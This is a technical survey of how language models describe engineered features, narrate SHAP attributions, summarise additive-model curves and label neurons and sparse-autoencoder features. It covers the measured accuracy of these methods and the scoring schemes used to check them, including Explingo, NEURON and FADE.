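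One of the features on Tang and Bosch's slides is `MIN(assessmentsmerged.PERCENTILE(score))`, which is almost the same as the example above. Its translation describes the student's lowest score, ranked "by the number of related clicks compared to their peers", but the formula contains only scores. The slides also class it as a feature made by multiplying others, although it involves no multiplication. Another slide uses a sum of clicks to illustrate how Featuretools works, so the mention of clicks may have come from there. A student who believed the translation might try to raise the value by clicking more, but that would not change it.

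In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, Tang and Bosch translate another Featuretools feature, `MAX(assessmentsmerged.CUM_COUNT(assessment_type))`, as the largest "count of how many assignments were submitted by the student so far". This is probably wrong for the same reason as the same-test reading of `PERCENTILE`. When Featuretools keeps a separate running count for each student, it adds "by" and the name of the student column to the feature's name. The lack of "by" here suggests that the count runs down the whole table. In that case, if student A's three rows come first and student B's two rows follow, B's value is 5, though B submitted two assignments.

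#### Three readings of one sentence

The TSFRESH example on Tang and Bosch's slides is harder to judge. They translate its name, `forumng__change_quantiles__f_agg_"var"__isabs_False__qh_0.6__ql_0.2`, as the variance (how spread out a set of numbers is) of "the difference in the number of forum clicks", leaving out "the lowest 20% and the highest 40% of values". Their translation doesn't specify whether to leave values out before or after taking the differences.

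Suppose a student's forum clicks, in order, are 0, 2, 3, 3, 9, 4, 1, 5, 2, 12. The 20th percentile of these numbers is 1.8 and the 60th is 3.4, so only the 2s and 3s lie inside the limits. Three reasonable readings give three different answers:

| Reading | Differences used | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a difference only if both neighbors lie inside the limits | +1, 0 | 0.25 |
| Drop the outside values, leaving 2, 3, 3, 2, then take differences | +1, 0, −1 | 0.67 |
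| Take all nine differences, then drop the lowest 20% and highest 40% of those | −3, −3, 0, +1 | 3.19 |

A comment in tsfresh's source code, "We only count changes that start and end inside the corridor", confirms the reading in the first row of the table. The function's documentation is less helpful. It refers to the average absolute change inside a corridor, although the settings in this feature's name specify a variance of signed changes, and it does not mention that both neighbors must be inside. A language model given only the documentation could easily produce any of the three readings.

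Tang and Bosch also list the steps of the calculation. According to their list, the software splits the series into segments at the two percentiles and pools the changes within every segment. If the segments are bands of values, the drop from 9 to 4 also counts, and the variance is 6.89.

A more exact translation would be "the variance of the changes between neighboring click counts, using only pairs in which both counts fall between the student's own 20th and 60th percentiles." This still omits that tsfresh returns zero when the two percentiles are equal. Suppose a student ignored the forum most of the time and then had two bursts of activity, with counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 15. Both percentiles are zero, so the feature is zero, just as it is for a student who clicked three times on every occasion. A reader would naturally take the first student's zero to mean steady behavior.

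#### Blocks of five, and sums of dates

In the trust paper, Tang and Bosch translate a tsfresh feature based on `agg_linear_trend` with a chunk length of 5. To compute it, tsfresh cuts the series into successive blocks of five, averages each block and fits a line to the averages. Tang and Bosch describe the feature as the correlation of a line drawn through "the average number of mouse clicks in the last 5 actions", which sounds instead like a moving average updated after every action.

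The ten values in the previous example form two blocks, with averages of 3.4 and 4.8. A line fits any two points exactly, so the correlation is 1. A five-value moving average instead produces six points and a correlation of about 0.85. The translation also leaves out that the feature counts only left clicks, which is clear from the full name.

In the slides, Tang and Bosch accurately translate `SUM(studentVle.date)` as "Adds up all the dates a student clicked on any course material". The data come from the UK's Open University and record a date as the number of days since the course began. A student who opened one page on day 30 therefore gets the same total as a student who opened one page on each of days 5, 10 and 15. The feature combines how often students used the material with how late in the course they used it, but readers can't tell this from the translation.

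A few examples are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they do matter for any experiment that uses such descriptions. If students find a feature confusing, the cause may be the wording of the description rather than the feature itself.

### Measured accuracy on related tasks

Larger tests exist for tasks that resemble parts of feature description, such as working out what the columns mean. Company databases often abbreviate column names, as in `eSal` for "employee salary", and a model that expands a name wrongly will misdescribe every feature built on that column.

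NameGuess, a system that Amazon researchers published in 2023, asks a language model to expand ten names at a time after showing it a few examples. In their test, GPT-4 got 69.3% right and people got 43.4%. Cai, Sheen and Doan (2025), in *Columbo*, argue that this test misleads in two ways. Software had made the abbreviations, some of them implausible, such as "mmj" for "medical". And an answer counted only if it matched the key exactly, so "picture credit" was wrong where the key had "photo credit". They added four datasets with abbreviations that people had written, drew up lists of synonyms and rescored NameGuess using GPT-4o:

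| Dataset | NameGuess, exact match | NameGuess, synonyms allowed | Columbo, synonyms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City open data (artificial abbreviations) | 70.5% | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| Finance | 54.4% | 73.8% | 87.6% |
| University | 50.6% | 63.2% | 92.2% |
| AdventureWorks, a Microsoft sample database | 64.7% | 72.6% | 93.3% |
| Environmental science | 52.5% | 65.3% | 90.7% |

Exact matching understated NameGuess's accuracy by 8 to 19 points. It also changed which datasets looked hard, since Finance seems harder than AdventureWorks in the first column of figures but slightly easier in the second. Columbo's gains come from giving the model more information and having it expand each name piece by piece. For example, a model might expand `RUSS_CD` as "Russian code", but it can work out "Russell code" if it knows the table is called `RUSSELL_INDEX`. Without such context, Columbo's accuracy on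 the university data fell from 92.2% to 76.6%.

If a model gets each column name right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all three names right for a three-column feature only about 73% of the time.

A score can also overstate accuracy. *Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (Chowdhury, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, 2026) counts an expansion as correct if its spelling similarity to the answer key is at least 0.85, so "order data" passes for "order date" with a score of 0.96. The paper's system reached 83% and 71% on two English customer databases but only 52% on German names from SAP business software. Agreement between two systems is also weak evidence that a description is right, because this system and a rival each got 89 of the 185 German names wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 37 of them.

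#### Describing data without a formula

Describing a time series is harder than describing a formula, because the model has to find the pattern itself. Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) built BEDTime, a benchmark of 46,843 time series, including share prices and newborns' heart rates, with descriptions. It tests whether a model can recognize a correct description, pick the correct one from four options, and write its own.

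Models did better when they saw the data as a plot than when they read the numbers as text. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the 17 models, correctly judged whether a description fitted a share-price series 79% of the time from a plot and 68% from numbers. Guessing would give 50%. On the heart-rate data, the figures were 69% and 63%.

For the writing task, three people graded 340 descriptions of long artificial series. Every description was coherent, but GPT-4o identified the right patterns in only 36% of cases when it worked from numbers, compared with 89% when it worked from plots. It placed the patterns correctly in 23% of cases from numbers and 75% from plots. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and GPT-5.4-mini did considerably better in an automatic comparison with the reference descriptions, but the result still shows that coherence is a poor guide to accuracy.

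*LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets a user circle a group of points on a chart and has GPT-5-mini describe how the group differs from the rest. The researchers compared giving the model summary statistics, so that it did not have to do the arithmetic itself, with giving it a 20% sample of the rows or all the rows. They checked its descriptions against the data by hand. For two of the four datasets, the full data did not fit into the prompt.

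Giving the model the statistics worked best. With them, its figures for a bank's customers were consistent across three trials, and it reported that every customer in one group had a personal loan. When it worked from sampled rows instead, it called such loans "very common" and once left out account balances, one of the group's most distinctive features. It also gave the average of the `pdays` column as −1, when the true average was 0.36. The dataset uses −1 for customers the bank had never contacted, so the model may have reported the most common entry instead of the average.

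The study gives no overall error rate, and copying a number from the prompt is an easy test of accuracy. It is still sensible to have software compute the numbers and the language model put them into words. One group of penguins contained several species, but the model failed to identify this from any of the three inputs. Even with the statistics, it mentioned only "broad variability".

### Four kinds of error

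The mistakes in these examples fall into four groups, and a round trip is better at finding some than others:

| Error | Example | Result of a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Clicks in a feature that uses only scores | The values disagree, or the new program needs a column that the formula never uses |
| Omitted condition | Counting only left clicks | The values disagree only if the data include other clicks |
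| Ambiguity | Leaving out "the lowest 20%" without specifying of what | Programs written from the same text disagree with one another |
| Correct but uninformative | Adding up all the dates | The description passes |

Invented content is the easiest to detect and probably the most harmful, because it can lead a reader to change something irrelevant. Searching the description for column names that are not in the formula would catch some of it without a round trip.

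Omitted conditions need more judgment. A description that listed every special case in the code would be accurate but unreadable, so a developer has to decide which ones matter. One way is to count how many students each one affects. If tsfresh returns zero for most students because their percentiles coincide, the description should include that condition, but a footnote is enough if it happens to one student in a thousand.

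Uninformative descriptions are the hardest to deal with, and checking can make them more common. A helpful description of `SUM(studentVle.date)` might be that high values usually belong to students who used a lot of material late in the course. It would fail the round trip because no program could recover the exact sum from it, while a description of the feature as a sum of dates would pass. A developer who kept only the descriptions that pass would discard the helpful one. It is better to write both, run the round trip on the exact one, and check the helpful one by looking at which students have high values.

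## Turning importance scores into prose, and how faithful the prose is

A description explains what a feature computes, but not why a model gave a particular customer a high risk score. Attributions explain individual predictions in numbers, such as `lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: -0.15, holiday_count: +0.08` for a forecast of a household's electricity use. Most homeowners would rather read that high use last week raised the forecast, the time of year lowered it, and a public holiday raised it slightly. Prose that explains a single prediction in this way is called a *narrative*.

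An established algorithm, usually SHAP, calculates the importance scores, and the language model only puts them into words. GPT-4 did this in an early example, *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023). Alexandra Zytek, who led the work on interpretable features described earlier, explains in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that dividing the work this way limits the opportunity for errors. It also makes errors easier to find, because readers can compare the text with a table of the scores.

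The alternative is to ask the language model to work out for itself what drives a prediction. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) tests this by giving a language model examples of another model's behavior. On data about blood donors, the language model imitated SHAP, and the features it chose as important had an agreement score of 0.68 with a logistic regression's own coefficients, where 1 is perfect. SHAP itself scored higher, at 0.77.

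Newer language models describe a prediction model better when they can run experiments on it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model sent its own queries to clinical prediction models. It described them more faithfully than an analyst's additive approximation did, and it found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs. Those runs covered only 24 flawed models, and a script written to detect the flaws also found nearly all of them. Still, the result weakens the case against direct explanation, at least where the language model can test the other model's behavior instead of guessing at it.

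### Explingo: a narrator and a grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses GPT-4o both as a narrator, which writes the text, and as a grader, which grades it.

For a house-price model, software first picks the features with the largest attributions, positive or negative, and lists each one's name, value and contribution. For one house, the entry for living space is `(Living area square feet, 2090.00, 16382.07)`, and the entry for its 983-square-foot second floor lists a contribution of 16,216.99.

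The prompt also includes a note on the format, a sentence on what the model predicts, and an instruction to turn the importance scores into a readable narrative. The narrator can then write that the living space "increases the predicted house price by about $16,400" and that the second floor adds about $16,200.

Without further guidance, the narrator tends to write long, stiff prose, with phrases such as "increasing the price by 16382.07 units". Users therefore write three to five narratives in the style they want, and the prompt includes some of them as examples. Software can add "bootstrapped" examples by having the narrator write more narratives and keeping only those that get top or near-top marks from the grader.

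There are four grades:

| Grade | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether everything in the narrative agrees with the attributions | 0 or 1; omitting a feature is not an error |
| Completeness | Whether the narrative covers every feature on the list | 0 if a feature is missing, 1 if only a value or direction is missing, 2 if nothing is |
| Fluency | How closely the style matches the user's examples | 0 to 4 |
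| Conciseness | How many words the narrative uses per feature | 0 to 4 |

GPT-4o gives each of the first three grades five times and the system takes the average. A formula gives the fourth. For a narrative with *L* words about *F* features and a limit of *m* words per feature, it is

$$4 \times \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\bigl(0,\ 2 - \tfrac{L}{Fm}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

If the limit is 15 words per feature, a narrative about two features gets 4 for up to 30 words, 2 for 45 words and 0 for 60 or more. The system then multiplies accuracy by 4 and completeness by 2, so each grade is worth up to 4 points and the total up to 16.

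To check the grader, Zytek and colleagues wrote 50 narratives to test its accuracy scores and 50 to test its completeness scores, many with deliberate faults, and labeled them by hand. The grader's scores matched 96% of the labels in each set. However, the researchers had revised the grader's prompts until they reached at least 95% agreement on these narratives, so agreement on new ones is probably lower.

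#### What happened when the researchers added examples

The main test used nine sets of hand-written narratives from four public datasets, on house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. The narrator produced 2,197 narratives under 13 prompt settings, including these:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
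| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 bootstrapped | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
| 5 hand-written, 5 bootstrapped | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 14.69 |

One hand-written example greatly improved the style, but the average accuracy grade fell from 100% of the maximum to 82%. The total still rose because the two style grades count for as much as the other two. A developer who compared only the totals in the first two rows would choose the shorter narratives, even though almost one in five of them is inaccurate.

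Some of these failures are the grader's mistakes. It gave 0 for accuracy to a mushroom narrative that matched its attributions. In one of the PDF sets, even the two best settings scored 0 for accuracy. The examples in that set use words such as "large", and the grader had no information about typical file sizes. But it may have been right to reject some of the narratives, since the published sample from that set calls a total size of 7 KB large.

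The benefit of bootstrapped examples is also less certain than it looks. The reported average accuracy for the two best settings is 3.80, but an average over nine sets cannot exceed 3.56 if one of them scores 0. The reported average therefore seems to leave out at least one difficult set. If the row for one hand-written example includes a set that scored 0, the other eight averaged 3.70, which is close to 3.80.

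Mistral 7B, a smaller language model, is the clearest example of why a narrative's style is a poor guide to its accuracy. Its narratives matched the style of the examples very closely, scoring 3.91 for fluency, but scored only 0.98 out of 4 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suggest using the grader to catch bad narratives before anyone reads them, and showing the usual chart instead. This is sensible for errors the grader can recognize, but it would have blocked every narrative in the PDF set.

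### Comparing a narrative with its attributions

A single accuracy grade does not show what is wrong with a narrative. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, use a language model only to extract information and leave the comparison to software. For each feature in a narrative, GPT-4o records its rank in importance, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, its value if the narrative gives one, and any reason for its effect. Software then calculates separate scores for rank, sign and value:

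$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\bigl[x_j = x_j^{*}\bigr].$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the rank, sign or value in the narrative, *x*ⱼ* is the correct one from the table, and *m* is the number of features for which the narrative gives that rank, sign or value. If a narrative about four features swaps the second and third most important ones but gets every sign right, its rank agreement is 0.5 and its sign agreement is 1.

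The extraction works well. When the researchers shuffled the attributions before generating 60 narratives, the method found errors in all 60. Human writers produced another 60, of which seven contained mistakes or were too ambiguous to check. The method wrongly flagged only one of the 53 correct ones.

The main comparison covered 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' results. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest of four repetitions:

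| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value | Sign, after the researchers reversed the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.29–0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.15–0.18 |
| People | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 | Not tested |

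On ordinary tables, the language models were about as accurate as people, except in the features' order of importance. Rank agreement was 13 to 19 points lower with a short prompt that did not tell the models to emphasize rank and sign.

The last column is more worrying. The researchers reversed the sign of every attribution before passing the table to the language model, then compared the narratives with the original signs. A model that copied the reversed table would score about 0.04 or less. Instead, the models changed 15% to 31% of the signs back. In the student data, they did this most often for the number of classes a student had failed, where the reversed table could imply that past failures help a student pass.

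People need explanations most when a model has learned something strange, and that is also when a language model is most likely to substitute common sense. In the child welfare project described earlier, the model rated a child's risk lower when the parents' dates of birth were missing. A narrator could easily write that missing dates raised the risk, and nobody would notice the problem.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the same checks to correct narratives before anyone reads them. After each draft, software lists the features with a wrong rank, sign or value, and the language model revises the text. In one example, the draft gave a student's rating for going out as 5 instead of 4 and reversed the effect of weekend drinking. The best combination, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90% after three rounds. The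 evaluator that supplies the feedback also determines when a narrative is fully faithful, so any error it misses will go uncorrected.

These scores also don't cover anything in the narrative that has no rank, sign or value. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a more thorough check that splits a text into individual claims and verifies each against a source.

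#### How much of the explanation a narrative covers

A narrative can avoid errors by mentioning very little. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, measure this for narratives about the risk that a patient with acute heart failure will die in the hospital. Their coverage score weights each feature by the size of its attribution:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T \cap M} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}.$$

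*T* is the set of most important features, *M* is the set that the narrative mentions, and φⱼ is the attribution of feature *j*. Suppose four features have attributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a narrative leaves out the last. The narrative covers 90% of the total attribution but only 75% of the features.

Average coverage in NEURON was 0.942. A stricter score, which counts a feature only if the narrative gives its name, value and direction, averaged 0.718. The narratives mentioned nearly everything important but often left out some of these details. Both averages come from 30 narratives that the system generated from the same patient data, so they are weak evidence of how well it works for other patients.

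The coverage score also excludes the features that are hardest to explain. The researchers had added 32 numbers that encode each patient's place in a network of medical concepts, and these helped the model predict. *T* leaves them out because nobody can interpret them individually.

A mention counts toward coverage even if it is false. A small language model that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried wrote in some narratives that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, although the data had a 0 for both and the prompt explained what 0 meant. The larger model they chose for the main test was more reliable, but it still added information from outside its sources.

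The paper reports that NEURON's narratives "substantially outperformed" SHAP on "human-aligned" criteria, scoring 0.807 to SHAP's 0.558. A language model gave these scores, not clinicians. The narratives scored only slightly higher on faithfulness, 0.761 to 0.753. Nearly all their advantage came from the model rating them as more plausible, more useful and easier to make sense of.

### Which choices affect the quality of a narrative

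These studies differ in their language models, prompts and prediction models, so it is hard to tell which of these matters most. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, varied all of them on one task, which was to forecast a French household's electricity use a week ahead. They used:

- four forecasting models, three of them machine-learning models and one a classical statistical model called SARIMAX
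- SHAP, LIME (a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction) or no attributions
- GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 3 8B as the writer
- eight ways of prompting

They tried these on three test weeks, left out some combinations that made no sense, and ended up with 660 narratives. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored each one from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each choice accounted for, with a dash where it had no significant effect:

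| Choice | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20% | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Prompting strategy | 14% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Forecasting model (without SARIMAX) | – | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| SHAP, LIME or no attributions | – | – | 2% | – |

The choice of language model mattered most. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama 3 8B 3.90. DeepSeek-R1's score may be slightly inflated because it was one of the two judges, and language models tend to favor their own writing. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were practically equal on accuracy.

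Elaborate prompts rarely justified the extra effort. A plain instruction scored 4.35 on average. Having the model write seven drafts and merge them raised the average to 4.44 but used seven times as many tokens. Telling the model to think step by step lowered the average to 4.17. Adding worked examples to the plain instruction reduced accuracy from 4.70 to 4.33, which supports Explingo's finding that examples can make narratives less accurate.

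The narratives about SARIMAX scored lowest when none of the models had attributions. This is surprising because statisticians can interpret SARIMAX's coefficients directly, and by one standard measure it forecast better than two of the three machine-learning models. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that language models may have been trained on more text about feature importance than about this kind of coefficient, but they did not test this.

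Surprisingly, attributions made almost no difference to the scores. Narratives with SHAP values averaged 4.28, and those without any attributions averaged 4.24. These averages don't show that a language model can explain a forecast just as well without attributions, because the judges were instructed to grade accuracy only against the information in the prompt and not to penalize a narrative for leaving out anything the prompt lacked. A language model without attributions could therefore guess why the forecast was made and still get full marks for accuracy, provided it copied the other numbers correctly.

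The task also made guessing easy, because anybody can think of reasons for a household to use more electricity in winter. High scores on this kind of rubric show that the text is clear and consistent with the prompt. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues themselves point out in a later paper, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), that the earlier scores measured properties of the text, not its usefulness.

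### Describing the curves of an additive model

Some models are simple enough to go into the prompt directly, without SHAP. A generalized additive model has one curve for each feature and adds up their heights:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p).$$

In a model of pneumonia deaths, *g*(*x*) is the log-odds of death, β₀ is a constant, and *f*₁ might show how much each age adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. The curves are the whole model, so describing them correctly is enough to describe the model correctly.

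*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkToEBM, software that converts each curve into text. GPT-4 describes the curves one at a time, and a final prompt combines the summaries into a description of the model. GPT-4 had to take the curves separately because the whole pneumonia model took up 43,592 tokens, more than it could then accept, while no curve exceeded 2,345.

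The researchers first tested whether GPT-4 could read the curves. It gave the correct height at a chosen point in 64 of 75 cases and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognized 11 of the 12 curves that only rise or only fall, but wrongly put 9 of the other 50 in the same group, though most of those almost qualified. GPT-3.5 could hardly do any of this and read only 3 of the 75 heights correctly. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

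They also checked whether GPT-4 was describing the curves or relying on prior knowledge from its training. In a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly described being male as raising the chance of survival, and called this counterintuitive. Its descriptions also matched the altered curves when the researchers inverted those in a model of iris flowers.

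This seems to contradict the experiment with reversed attributions, where language models often changed the signs back, but two examples are much weaker evidence than several hundred narratives. The prompts may also matter. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked why each feature had its effect, and they suspect that having to justify an absurd table makes a model more likely to change it. Letting the model call a result surprising, as GPT-4 did with the *Titanic*, is probably safer.

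TalkToEBM only works for additive models. A model with hundreds of interacting features has no short set of curves to describe, so developers usually have to use attributions instead.

### When the numbers mislead

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explicitly assume that the SHAP table is faithful to the prediction model. If that assumption fails, a narrative can report every rank, sign and value in the table correctly and still mislead the reader about the model.

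Suppose a bank's model flags a payment as fraud when the card and the shop are from different countries. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that half the cards are domestic and half foreign, and that each kind is used equally often at home and abroad. The base value is then 0.5. A domestic card used abroad gets a prediction of 1, and SHAP splits the difference equally:

$$0.5 + \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{domestic card}} + \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{shop abroad}} = 1.$$

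The model's output depends only on whether the card and the shop are from the same country, which two separate attributions cannot express. A faithful narrative of those attributions would be "The payment looks suspicious because the card is domestic and because the shop is abroad." A reader would naturally conclude that domestic cards are riskier, even though a domestic card is the safe one at a shop in the home country.

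Attributions can also be unstable. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues made small changes to the inputs of their heart failure model, the set of top features overlapped with the original set by only 0.748 on average, where 1 means the sets are identical. Readers of a sentence about "the most important factors" would not learn from it that slightly different measurements might have produced a different list.

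Most prompts include only a few attributions, and the ones left out can matter a great deal. In the sample narrative that Lukassen and colleagues print, the forecast is 175.44 kWh and the base value is 152.00, so the attributions should add up to 23.44. The five in the sample prompt add up to 5.35. The remaining 18.09 must come from the four features left out of the prompt, which record the household's use four to seven weeks earlier. The narrative would pass a check against the five numbers, even though it presents last week's use as the main driver, contributing about 12 kWh, and omits the larger combined contribution of the older weeks.

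A narrative's accuracy also depends on the feature descriptions in the prompt. Nearly all the features in these studies were easy to understand, such as living area or age. If the feature were `MIN(assessments.PERCENTILE(score))` and the prompt contained the wrong description from earlier, the narrative would repeat the error that the student was being "compared with peers on the same test", even though the feature's sign, rank and value could all be correct.

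#### Reasons that are not in the scores

Many narratives go beyond the attributions and explain why a feature had its effect. The sample electricity narrative correctly reports that the time of year lowered the forecast by about 8 kWh, then adds that "Autumn weather may reduce heating/cooling needs". The prompt contained no information about the weather, so the language model supplied this explanation from general knowledge. The explanation is reasonable, but the forecasting model may have learned a different pattern, such as the family's vacations.

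Software cannot easily catch bad reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. When they deliberately made 47 reasons less sensible, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But it did not rise consistently in the narratives with reversed attributions, perhaps because the language models had written plausible reasons for false effects. Even a perfect test of plausibility would not show whether a reason was correct.

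Zytek and colleagues nevertheless see such reasons as a useful future addition. Their example is a house whose price estimate is higher because it was built in 1930, which a narrative might explain by better building materials and a unique history. That explanation would be wrong if the old houses in the data cost more because they were near the center of town, and the attributions would not show the error.

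GPT-4's description of the pneumonia model offers reasons in a better way. High levels of creatinine usually mean a patient's kidneys are working badly, but the model's estimate of the risk of death fell at levels above about 5. GPT-4 called this surprising and suggested two possible explanations: the model had seen too few such patients to learn the pattern properly, or those patients had received more intensive care. A clinician rated the response as accurate and potentially useful. Both explanations are guesses, but GPT-4 presented them as such, and a hospital can check them by counting the patients and looking up how doctors treated them.

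## Describing features learned inside neural networks

A *learned feature* is one that a neural network forms during training. A description of it is a hypothesis about when the feature responds, because there is no code to check the description against. Researchers test the description by using it to predict how the feature will respond to new text.

The simplest learned feature is a single neuron. At each word or piece of a word (a *token*), a neuron in a language model takes in a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the text so far. It returns one number, its *activation*:

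$$a = \sigma(w \cdot h).$$

The weights *w* come from training, and σ is a fixed function that keeps most negative values near zero. The neuron then multiplies *a* by another fixed list of numbers and adds the result to what the model passes on to later layers. Many newer models use a slightly more elaborate version. Because *h* contains hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers, putting the formula into English would explain nothing.

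Neurons are also hard to describe because many respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The usual explanation, given in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of thousands of new features, only a few of which are active at a time. SAE features have activations too, so researchers can describe them with the same methods.

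### Predicting activations from a description

Researchers used to inspect neurons by hand, which is hopeless for a large network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, in four steps:

1. Software runs GPT-2 XL on a large amount of text and finds the passages where the neuron's activation is highest.
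2. GPT-4 sees five of these passages, with the activation next to each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
3. GPT-4 then sees the description and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
4. Software scores the description by the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}.$$

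Suppose a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is only "belt":

| Token | He | has | three | wins | under | his | belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Prediction from "belt" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is high, at 0.91. Adding the sentence "She bought a leather belt", on which the feature stays at zero, lowers the correlation over both sentences to 0.57, even though the prediction is wrong for only one of the five new words. Few random passages mention a belt of any kind, so a test that uses only some random passages and the ones that activate the feature most strongly could easily miss the mistake.

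Most scores in 2023 were poor. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them. They also rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions.

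A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the model predicting the activations is bad, or that no short description would fit. High scores are ambiguous too, because the predicting model may be good at guessing patterns. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly, treating each as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described.

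Later researchers kept the basic method but changed parts of it. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these changes. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the descriptions that scored best at predicting activations, and the fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-4o mini. Paulo and colleagues showed the describing model 40 passages from a wide range of activations, because using only the strongest passages tends to produce a neat description that misses part of what the feature does. They also replaced the token-by-token predictions with a simpler yes-or-no judgment of whether a text fits the description.

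### Why one score is not enough

A description can be wrong in several ways, and a single correlation mixes them together. FADE has four measures instead:

| Measure | What the researchers do | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Have a language model write texts from the description, and compare the feature's activations on them with those on ordinary text | The description is too vague, or wrong |
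| Responsiveness | Have a language model mark which real texts contain the concept, and compare activations on texts with and without it | The concept makes little difference to the feature |
| Purity | Use the same marked texts to see whether the highest activations all belong to texts with the concept | The feature also responds strongly to other things |
| Faithfulness | Turn the feature up or down while the model writes, and count how often the concept appears | The feature doesn't make the model write about the concept |

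Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|, where the AUC compares the feature's activations on texts with and without the concept. An AUC of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 0.8.

Purity is an average precision. Suppose that, of four texts sorted from highest to lowest activation, only the first and third contain the concept. Precision, the share of texts so far that contain the concept, is 100% at the first text and 67% at the third, so purity is their average, 0.83.

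Faithfulness compares *R*₀, the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is off, with the highest share at any other setting:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max\bigl(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0\bigr)}{1 - R_0}.$$

If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and in 28% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2.

The belt example comes from FADE, where "belt" described a real feature that responds to "under someone's belt". Its clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about the kind people wear. Its responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activate the feature contain the word. These scores suggest that the feature is fine but the description needs to be narrower. Another feature responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. Its clarity and purity were both low, and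 a small change of wording would not fix that.

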